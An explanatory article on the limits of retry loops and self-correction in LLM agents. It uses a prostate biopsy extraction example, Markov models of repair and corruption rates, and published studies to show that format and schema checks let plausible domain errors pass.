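# Limits of self-correction in LLM agents: why retry loops miss domain-specific errors

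## What a retry loop checks, and which errors it cannot see

Self-correction in large language model (LLM) agents means testing an agent's output and, if the test fails, asking the agent's model to produce it again. An LLM is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent, as the software developer Simon Willison defines it, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools may run code, query a database or open files, and their results go into the model's prompt for the next step. One job for such agents is clinical feature extraction, which turns free-text records or study metadata into defined variables such as diagnosis, tumour stage or case-control status.

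The usual form of self-correction is a retry loop. The model generates an answer, and a check (a parser, schema, test, rule, another model or a person) accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the surrounding program prompts the model again with the failure message, until an answer passes or the attempts run out. Instructor, a Python library for getting structured data out of LLMs, works this way. According to Nous Research, an AI developer, it compares the output with a declared data type, returns the validation error to the model and retries up to three times by default.

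In that description's example, the text is "John, age unknown", but the data type requires an age, so the loop returns an error saying the age field is required. According to the description, the next attempt will produce a better extraction, but the text contains no age. If the field accepts only a number, the model can complete the loop successfully only by inventing an age.

### Two loops in use

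*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways of coupling a language model with a rule engine, a program that derives conclusions from explicit rules. Its "Critique and Repair" pattern is a retry loop in which rules classify the failure and the next prompt contains both the problem and the faulty reply. Changing the prompt matters because a model at temperature zero, the setting without random variation, gives the same reply to the same input. The loop stops after a fixed number of attempts, or earlier if the same failure message comes back twice. In one recorded run, the model drafted a rule without its final full stop. The engine rejected the draft, the new prompt included the message "expected '.'", and the second draft passed all its test cases.

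The pattern distinguishes six kinds of failure. A wrong format, a statement without support in the source, a forbidden action, an incomplete answer and a failed call to the model each lead to a definite response. The sixth kind is "plausible but wrong". The catalogue has no repair message for it, because nothing in the reply shows the error. Finding it requires grounding in a source, a second reader or a person.

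*DoctorAgents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of loop to program code. The system writes machine-learning programs for small clinical datasets, for tasks such as predicting death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of measurements. It runs each program within a time budget. If the program crashes or overruns, the system sends the code and error trace to a "Repairer" model, which is instructed to fix only that error, and then runs the result again. In the experiments, the retry limit was five. The loop checks only that a program finishes in time without crashing. If a program meant to use the first 48 hours also read a blood value from hour 60, it would still finish, with an inflated score, and the Repairer would never receive it. Another model reviews the finished program for correctness, but that review is a separate check with its own reliability.

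### Four levels of check

An invented case illustrates what these loops catch and what they miss. A pathologist examines a prostate biopsy, which consists of thin cylinders of tissue called cores, and writes that cancer fills 6 mm of a 12 mm core. An agent has to record the percentage of the core that contains cancer, and it returns "percent involved: 6". A script then averages this value with those of the patient's other cores.

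| Question | What the check needs | Result for "percent involved: 6" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it parse? | the grammar of the format | passes |
| Does it fit the schema? | the required fields, types and permitted values | passes, as a number between 0 and 100 |
| Does it run? | an interpreter, libraries and input of the right shape | passes, the script finishes |
| Is it true in the domain? | the note, and knowledge of how pathologists report cores | fails, the right value is 50 |

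The loop does not retry, because the answer passed every automatic check. If the patient's other eleven cores are free of cancer, the script reports a mean involvement of 0.5 per cent when the true mean is about 4.2 per cent, and the wrong mean also looks ordinary.

A stricter schema would not catch this error. Schema validation uses only the output and the schema, so the same output gets the same verdict whatever is in the note. Another patient's core may really have 6 per cent involvement, which would make "percent involved: 6" correct, so any range that excludes the wrong 6 also excludes the right one. Running the script brings in the data, but it returns to the loop only whether an error or a timeout occurred. Parsing, schema validation and execution therefore need no knowledge of the case, which is why they take little effort to apply and work equally well for invoices and tumours. A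 domain error is an output that is well formed and runs but is wrong by the standards of its field. To find one, a check has to use information from outside the output.

The levels describe information, and software can mix them. A schema tool can require an end date to follow a start date, which is a small piece of knowledge about the world. A unit test that compares a program's result with a known answer also checks truth, though only for that one answer, because somebody supplied it.

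The obstacle in the biopsy example occurs in real prostate biopsy reports at Stanford, as Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) found in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, which introduced the extraction system SNOW. In some reports, the diagnosis section gives only the length of the cancer, so the reader has to find the length of the core in a denser part of the text and divide the cancer length by it. The reports also vary between centimetres and millimetres, which creates a second way to get a wrong answer within the permitted range. An agent that divides 0.6 cm by 12 mm without converting gets 5 per cent instead of 50. When clinicians wrote the prompt for the Stanford group, they explicitly told the model to do the division.

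A format retry can even make such an error harder to find. If the agent had returned "6 mm", the schema would have rejected it because the field takes a number. The easiest repair is to delete the unit, which lets the answer pass but removes the one sign that would have alerted a human reader.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often well-formed answers are wrong. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every returned value with a reference answer. On 5,000 text records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.97 per cent of the time, but it got only 82.5 per cent of the values right, and every value right in only 48.6 per cent of the records. On meeting transcripts, the best model got 23.7 per cent of the values right. In one transcript, a product's target market was ages 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35",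 an error that no schema check would catch. The scoring requires an exact match, so "USA" for "United States" counts as an error, as does a correct list in a different order. The models also ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. A reader would therefore probably call fewer than 17.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's text values wrong, though the gap between 99.97 and 82.5 per cent is far too wide for spelling variants alone to explain.

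Singh and colleagues also tested three models on 115 meeting transcripts with the provider enforcing the schema as the model wrote. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly reflects more answers fitting the schema, because the benchmark scores every value in a malformed answer as zero. Correcting for this by dividing by the share of answers that fitted the schema gives about 27.6 per cent correct without enforcement and 28.2 per cent with it. Enforcement is a different mechanism from a retry, but both act on the format, so a format retry would probably not do much better on the values.

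In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-5-nano, extract data from web pages and discarded outputs that failed the schema. The remaining outputs are roughly those that a schema-based retry loop would accept. Three of the researchers compared 100 of them with the pages and changed 272 of 858 values (31.7 per cent), editing 77 of the 100 outputs. They worked from the model's drafts, which tends to leave doubtful values in place, and they report no measure of agreement between annotators. The pages came from the general web, so the figure does not carry over to medicine, but it does show that every output can pass a schema check while a large share of the values are wrong.

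### Three ways a loop can fail

In all these cases, the wrong answer passes the check, so the loop does not retry and allowing more attempts makes no difference.

A retry loop can also fail when the check catches an error but the model cannot use the error message. Suppose a hospital adds a rule that compares the percentage with the lengths in the note. If the message is "value inconsistent with note", the model must work out which length to divide by which. The message "Divide the involved length by the core length" specifies the calculation. Handschuh and colleagues report a similar difference in their work on model-drafted rules. The first repair request succeeded in 5 of 10 cases before the message named the fix, and in 10 of 10 when it did. The sample is small, and drafting rules is a different task from reading records, but the result is in the expected direction.

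The remaining failure is a corrupted answer, a correct answer that becomes wrong after a retry. Suppose a rule flags every involvement below 10 per cent as a likely confusion of millimetres and percentages. It catches the wrong 6 in the example, but it also flags a patient whose core really is 6 per cent involved. After receiving a message that its answer is suspect, the model may change it to 60. Checks that compare wording carry the same risk. If a loop used the exact-match scoring of the benchmark above, the correct answer "USA" would trigger a retry.

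These failures need different remedies, which can conflict. A check that never fires needs more information, and more attempts won't help. An unusable message needs rewriting, though another attempt may occasionally succeed by luck. Corruption requires a more selective check, or a rule that keeps the first answer unless there is good evidence against it. Making a check more sensitive usually raises both its catch rate (the share of wrong answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers it flags). Whether the loop improves results overall depends on both rates and on what the model does with the message.

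### Measuring the effect of a retry

To score any of this, researchers need a reference standard: answers made by experts, against which they compare the output. Where the task is to find items, such as the patients with a given diagnosis, they usually report two proportions. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right. Recall is the share of true items that the system found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

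F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a set where 20 patients have the diagnosis, an agent flags 25 patients, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.60, its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so an agent cannot get a high F1 by flagging every patient.

An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which items it counts. Brach and colleagues compute F1 over field names, and GPT-5.6 scores 0.986 against their corrected answers. Its score for the contents of those fields is 0.595, but that score partly measures similarity of wording, so it is not the share of correct values. Reference standards also contain errors. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3 per cent of their text records still contained a mistake after review, and they corrected those they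 found.

Studies of retry loops also differ in what they can establish. A formal model derives how accuracy changes for given success and error rates of the LLM and the check, but those rates have to come from elsewhere. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the feedback, and hold the rest fixed to find its causal effect for the models and tasks they tested. Counterfactual measurement establishes what a working system would have returned without one of its parts, for instance by scoring the answer from before the first retry alongside the final one. Case analysis traces single failures closely enough to show that a mechanism occurs, but not how often. In an expert audit, specialists count the domain errors in output that has already passed the check. This shows how many errors remain, but not whether a different loop would have removed them.

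Isolating the effect of a retry loop requires comparing results with and without it. A high final score may reflect first answers that were already good, and a program repaired after a crash can still compute the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues came close to this comparison with DoctorAgents. On the task of predicting readmission to intensive care, they removed the agent that plans the program and, separately, the memory of earlier changes. The best validation score fell from about 0.255 to 0.246 and 0.215, respectively. They left the Repairer in place throughout, so the experiment does not measure what the retries contributed.

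## Formal models of repeated revision

A retry repairs some wrong answers and corrupts some correct ones, so its net effect depends on both rates. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), describe this with a two-state Markov model: an answer is either correct or incorrect, and its next state depends only on its current one. Let A be the share of answers that are correct before a revision. The Error Correction Rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that become correct, and the Error Introduction Rate (EIR) is the share of correct answers that become wrong. After one revision, the correct answers are the old ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model repaired:

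A′ = A(1 − EIR) + (1 − A)ECR

Subtracting A gives the change in accuracy, (1 − A)ECR − A × EIR, which is positive only if

ECR / EIR > A / (1 − A)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers for each wrong one. If an agent has extracted 100 diagnoses and 80 are correct, this ratio is four, so the ECR has to be more than four times the EIR for accuracy to rise. If ECR = 0.2 and EIR = 0.1, a round of revision repairs 4 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and corrupts 8 of the 80 correct ones, and accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

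Further rounds move accuracy towards ECR / (ECR + EIR), or about 0.67 here, where each round corrupts as many answers as it repairs. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ECR − EIR = 0.7, so the next values are about 0.73 and 0.71. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. An agent that began at 0.50 with the same rates would improve to 0.55 after one round and then approach 0.67. Revision therefore lowers an agent's accuracy if it starts above the limit and raises it if it starts below.

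### Measured rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already derived the same recursion and limit under other names, and they tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They asked each question again for five rounds, with the model's previous answer in the prompt, and predicted the whole accuracy curve from rates estimated in a single round. The predictions closely matched the measurements. For Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, accuracy approached the predicted limit on all eight datasets without exceeding it. Agreement in the first round is nearly automatic because the rates come from one round, so the evidence for the theory comes from the later rounds.

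Yang and colleagues also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at values from 0 to 100 per cent by choosing which answers it received. On each of three datasets, the model ended at the same accuracy wherever it started. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B closed about 40 per cent of the remaining gap to its limiting accuracy in each round, while Qwen2.5-7B closed under 5 per cent.

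Stronger models have less to gain from repeated revision. Liu and Meng tested it on GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and StrategyQA (yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning). Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for o4-mini, and fell for GPT-5 and four other models. The abstract gives the number of models as seven, but these results cover eight.

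The models that avoided a loss all had an EIR below 0.5 per cent. That cutoff was observed for these models and tasks and does not come from the formula, which sets a threshold on the ratio of ECR to EIR that depends on accuracy. At 95 per cent accuracy, the ECR has to exceed 19 times the EIR, so an EIR of 0.5 per cent requires an ECR above 9.5 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy, the same EIR requires an ECR above only 0.75 per cent.

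*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems and another model, Qwen 2.5, chose between them. This selection corrupted about 1.6 per cent of the correct first answers and repaired about 12 per cent of the wrong ones, raising accuracy from 71.8 to 74.0 per cent. For accuracy to rise from that starting point, the repair rate had to be more than about 2.5 times the corruption rate, and it was about 7 times as high.

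The requirement may be even harder for strong models to meet if their remaining errors are also harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors that resist self-correction. Their ECR would then fall as the ratio it has to reach rises.

Liu and Meng also tried to lower the EIR directly, with a prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first. This cut the EIR from 2 per cent to zero and turned a 6.2-point loss in accuracy into a 0.2-point gain. An EIR of 2 per cent can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several. They ran both prompts on the same questions, so the lower EIR plausibly caused the improvement, though the new prompt may have changed other behaviour too. Accuracy barely rose even when the model introduced no new errors, so it must have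 been correcting very few existing ones.

Accuracy before and after a revision is not enough to determine the rates at which the revision repairs wrong answers and corrupts correct ones. Reitich shows this with a published result in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 GSM8K problems and went from 191 correct to 183, a net loss of eight. Since nine answers were wrong at the start, the revision may have corrupted eight answers and repaired none, or corrupted 17 and repaired all nine. To tell these apart, a developer has to record whether each answer was correct before and after the retry.

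### Where the check enters

In a retry loop, the model revises only the answers that the check flags. A wrong answer becomes correct if the check catches it and the model repairs it, so the ECR is the catch rate times the chance of a successful repair. Likewise, the EIR is the false-alarm rate times the chance that the model spoils a correct answer after a false alarm.

Suppose a check has a catch rate of 0.20 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, and revision corrects half of the flagged wrong answers but makes half of the flagged correct answers wrong. The ECR is then 0.10 and the EIR is 0.01. Starting from 70 per cent accuracy, one round gains 3 percentage points and loses 0.7. Starting from 95 per cent, it gains 0.5 points and loses 0.95, so accuracy falls. If the only remaining errors are domain errors and the check catches none of them, the ECR is zero, and revision can lower accuracy but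 not raise it.

Oracle feedback never flags a correct answer, so it doesn't lead the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. With an EIR of zero, accuracy converges to 100 per cent for any constant ECR above zero. Yang and colleagues observed this convergence when they gave their models an oracle. A deployed agent has no oracle, so results obtained with one are weak evidence of how the agent's own loop will perform.

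### Retrying until an answer passes

Some loops discard a rejected answer and draw a new one instead of revising it. Suppose each attempt is independent and correct with probability p, the check has catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, and the loop continues until an answer passes. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p(1 − f), and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). The accuracy of accepted answers is therefore

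p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

The formula does not include the number of attempts, because an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. The table applies the formula to assumed rates, p = 0.70 and f = 0.02, not measured ones.

| Catch rate | First attempts accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 69.6% |
| 0.20 | 92.6% | 74.1% |
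| 0.50 | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.80 | 74.6% | 92.0% |
| 0.90 | 71.6% | 95.8% |

With a catch rate of 0.20, unlimited retries raise accuracy to about 74 per cent. Nearly all of that gain comes within two attempts, because by then 99.5 per cent of cases have an accepted answer. Accuracy rises only if the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate. A check that catches no errors leaves accuracy at 70 per cent, or slightly lower if it also rejects some correct answers.

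Most agents make a mixture of errors. Suppose that of 100 first answers, 70 are correct, 10 are malformed and 20 contain domain errors, and that a schema check rejects only the 10 malformed answers. If the retries split in the same proportions, repeating them until every answer passes raises the number of correct answers from 70 to about 78, but also raises the number of domain errors from 20 to about 22.

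In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on code. They used HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+, which has the same tasks with many more tests. The original tests served as the check, and the extended tests as the reference standard. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. In one task, which asked for the positive numbers in a list, a faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

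Among the programs that passed, those written by weaker models were less often correct. For several of these models, passing programs were less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match it. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile solutions. The formula explains part of the pattern without that assumption. With a catch rate of 0.9 and no false alarms, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time reaches 81 per cent accuracy among accepted answers, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time reaches 99 per cent.

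The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a wrong program does when it passes the check. When that harm was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks are short Python functions, so the best number will differ for other models and tasks. The ceiling applies in any field where wrong answers can pass the check.

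### Errors that come back

The formula assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw with the same chance of success, but an agent that misreads a reporting convention will probably misread it again. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the agent always gets 700 right and always gets the other 300 wrong in the same way. Suppose also that the check always accepts or always rejects a given answer. With the rates used above, it rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 14 of the correct ones on every attempt. The loop accepts 926 answers, of which 686 are correct, again 74 per cent. With independent attempts, it would have answered all 1,000 cases and got 741 right. Here the retries add no correct answers. The only benefit is a list of 74 unresolved cases for a person to look at, and that list is lost if the loop returns its last attempt when it reaches the limit.

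Real cases lie between these extremes. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, which could not happen if every task were equally hard. They found that task difficulty was strongly bimodal. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the later attempts went to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

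Suppose half the cases have a 95 per cent chance of success per attempt and the other half 45 per cent, which still averages 70 per cent. If the check rejects 20 per cent of wrong answers and 2 per cent of correct ones, 74 per cent of the answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, but only 60 per cent of those accepted on the second. Accepted answers that needed a retry therefore deserve more suspicion, even though they passed the same check.

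*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* follows GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repeatedly use feedback to repair their own programs on four benchmarks in Python and Java, and finds that recovery also depends overwhelmingly on the task. An average repair rate therefore hides the difference between tasks where the models recover quickly and tasks where they hardly recover at all. In clinical work, too, repeated runs can return an identical error.

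### A second model as the check

A second model can catch some of the first model's errors if it answers the same question and the loop flags any disagreement. An error gets through only if the second model gives the same wrong answer. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and its wrong answer matches the first model's one time in three, the catch rate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.83. The catch rate drops if the wrong answers match more often.

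Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models' wrong answers match. They used answers by 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. In the example above, a match rate of 60 per cent lowers the catch rate from 0.83 to 0.70.

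Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared errors more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture, which limits the benefit of choosing a different supplier. A strong second model makes fewer errors than a weak one, but its errors are more likely to coincide with those of a strong first model.

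The effect is visible when one model grades another's work. Kim and colleagues scored models against the answers of other, leading models instead of the correct answers. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they shared the error, which in a retry loop is a missed error. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong on any question they got wrong themselves, which in a retry loop is a false alarm.

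Agreement can be even higher in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a panel of models on multiple-choice questions about that subject. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 voters made independent errors and each was right only 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

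If neither model knows a domain convention, the second will err on nearly every case that the first gets wrong. If their wrong answers match 87 per cent of the time, the catch rate would be about 0.13. The 87 per cent figure comes from multiple-choice questions, where models tend to choose the same few plausible wrong options. An extraction field such as tumour size has many possible wrong values, so two careless errors will seldom match. But the models' answers will still match exactly if both copy a length in millimetres into a percentage field.

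### New information and changing rates

Both formulas treat the rates as given, but feedback is meant to change them. A message that names the missing calculation, as in the biopsy example, may raise the chance of repair from near zero to near one, so an error that recurs on every fresh attempt can disappear in a single round. The two-state model can describe this afterwards as a high ECR, but it cannot predict it from the ECR measured without the message.

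Reitich measured how much the supplied information matters by giving one model another's worked solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems. After seeing Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral, the weaker model at this task, corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 correct answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent. When Llama saw Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent.

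Additional material can also lead a model to break a good answer. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama revised 357 short programs that had already passed their unit tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. The experiment left out programs that had failed, so it does not show whether the same material would have helped Llama repair any of them.

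The rates also depend on the mix of cases. Reitich used rates from one set of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on another. When the mix of easy and hard problems stayed the same, predictions from average rates had a mean error of 0.8 percentage points. When the mix changed, the error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced it to 3.8. A hospital that measures its loop's rates on routine biopsies should therefore expect different rates on difficult referrals.

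Evidence is mixed on whether the rates stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant over five rounds for Llama3-8B, but they tested only revision without outside feedback. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse at verifying their own answers over successive rounds, and that corrections based on this verification broke more answers than they fixed.

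Even if the model behaves the same way in every round, the average repair rate can fall, because the easily repaired errors tend to be fixed first. Suppose 100 wrong answers consist of 50 slips, each with a 40 per cent chance of repair per round, and 50 domain errors that the loop never repairs. The first round fixes 20 answers, an ECR of 0.20. The second fixes 12 of the remaining 80, an ECR of 0.15, and the third fixes about 7 of 68, or roughly 0.11. If the first-round rate stayed constant, about 51 errors would remain after three rounds, and eventually none. In this example, about 61 remain after three rounds, and the number never falls below 50.

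## Experiments in which a model reviews its own answer without outside information

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without outside information. To catch an error, it must detect on a second reading what it missed when it wrote the answer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with four models on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and listed any problems, then answered again with the review in the prompt. It did at most two rounds of review and re-answering. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models answered 200 questions from each. The last column of the table shows results from a version in which an oracle stopped the loop as soon as the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues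 ran that version only with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Model | Test | First answer correct | After one review | After two reviews | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
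| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | – |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

Without the oracle, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-3.5 left 74.7 per cent of its GSM8K answers unchanged through both reviews. When it did change an answer, it more often turned a right one wrong than a wrong one right. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after the first review, so that review must have turned at least 49 per cent of the correct answers wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards one of them.

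The evidence of harm is much weaker for GPT-4-Turbo. With a differently worded review prompt, its GSM8K score fell only from 91.5 to 91.0 per cent, a difference of one question in 200. Still, none of the three review prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 raised accuracy.

### Where the earlier gains came from

Before this study, researchers had reported that self-correction with a method called RCI raised scores by about 7 percentage points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. Others had reported gains with Reflexion on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Both methods used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with this oracle feedback, but the gains disappeared when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

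Because the oracle has the model retry only wrong answers, even random guessing would raise accuracy. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a program replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a random guess among the other four, and guessed once more among the remaining three if that was also wrong, it would fix about half of the errors. Accuracy would rise from 75.8 to about 87.9 per cent. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent with the oracle, so random guessing could have produced most of that gain.

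Some other gains came from the wording of the prompts. In Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text, the review prompt for one writing task described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. Huang and colleagues moved those requirements into the first prompt. A single call to the model then scored 81.8, compared with 61.1 for the original seven-call procedure, and adding the reviews lowered the score to 75.1. Similarly, in clinical extraction, if only the review prompt explains how to calculate core involvement, the results will improve after the review because of that explanation, which would work equally well in the first prompt.

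Letting copies of one model criticise each other did not help much either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating GSM8K problems reached 83.0 per cent accuracy with nine responses per problem. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2 per cent.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by examining error-finding and correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 for five kinds of task, including sorting words alphabetically and multi-step arithmetic, and recorded the first wrong step in each. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the mistakes and agreed almost perfectly.

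Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right for 52.9 per cent of the solutions. When the models judged every step separately, and especially when they reasoned about each one, they wrongly reported mistakes in many more of the solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happened because every extra judgement is another chance to raise a false alarm.

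When Tyen and colleagues told the model where the mistake was, its accuracy rose on all five tasks, with little damage to answers that were already correct. This shows that repair was not the main obstacle on these tasks. However, a deployed loop would not have this information, because the location is oracle feedback that reveals both that a mistake exists and where it is. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect mistakes, and it did so better than a prompted large model, even though it was trained on other tasks.

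### A challenge that contains no information

A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones has little basis for keeping a right answer when someone challenges it. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of challenging a model's answers with their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. On average, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy.

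The models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their changes were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3 per cent of its wrong answers and 10.4 per cent of its correct ones. But 88.4 per cent of its first answers were correct, so it changed more correct answers than wrong ones overall. Even if every changed wrong answer had become correct, it would have gained about 3.5 points and lost about 9.2. The measured net loss was 6.4 points.

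The wording of the challenge also affected accuracy. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered it by 7.2 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Telling a model in a retry message that its answer is wrong is therefore likely to do more damage after a false alarm than asking it to confirm the answer. Losses also varied by field, from 4.9 points on logical fallacies to 30.1 on questions about consumer contracts. Laban and colleagues attribute the larger losses to complex technical domains and to tasks that need complex factual reasoning. These models are old, and additional training on artificial conversations of this kind reduced the loss for one small model by 60 per cent, so current models may well lose less accuracy when challenged.

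### Why domain errors are harder to notice

The mistakes in these tests leave evidence in the text. Recalculating 5 × 16 shows that 96 is wrong, and a sorted list with a missing word is shorter than the original. The incorrect biopsy value "percent involved: 6" leaves no such evidence. An agent that mistakes the number next to the word "cancer" for the percentage can reread the note, find the 6 and confirm its answer. Because the agent reviews the answer with the same misreading that produced it, a careful second reading may only make it more confident.

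Lee (2026) gives a small example with current models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*. Lee showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The boy had written the most formal answer. Three models (Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o) did no better than guessing, yet their average stated confidence was 73 to 88 per cent. In five of the six models, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. A loop that retried only low-confidence answers would have missed many of these errors.

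Lee also added a sentence to the prompt asking the models to consider that writers adapt their style to their audience. This raised one model's accuracy by 21 percentage points and brought another to a perfect or near-perfect score, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. The study used only three texts, chosen for their misleading style, so it cannot show how common such errors are. The models also had no chance to revise their answers. The study does show that a current model can be confidently wrong when nothing in the text contradicts its answer.

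### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

Li divided self-correction into detection (noticing that an answer is wrong), localization (finding the wrong step) and correction. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, and each then worked on its own wrong answers.

| Model | First answers correct | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected on review | Corrected with a self-generated hint |
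|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |

The strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The evidence for this is weak because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected five. Its true correction rate could plausibly lie between 6 and 35 per cent, a range that includes the rates of both other models.

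Li bases the hypothesis of deeper errors on the types of mistakes each model made. Of DeepSeek-Chat's errors, 77 per cent came from misinterpreting the problem or from faulty logic, while 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's were slips in calculation. However, the models classified their own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may also misjudge how it went wrong. If the pattern holds, it matters for clinical work, because misreading what a field or a note means is closer to misinterpreting a problem than to a slip in arithmetic.

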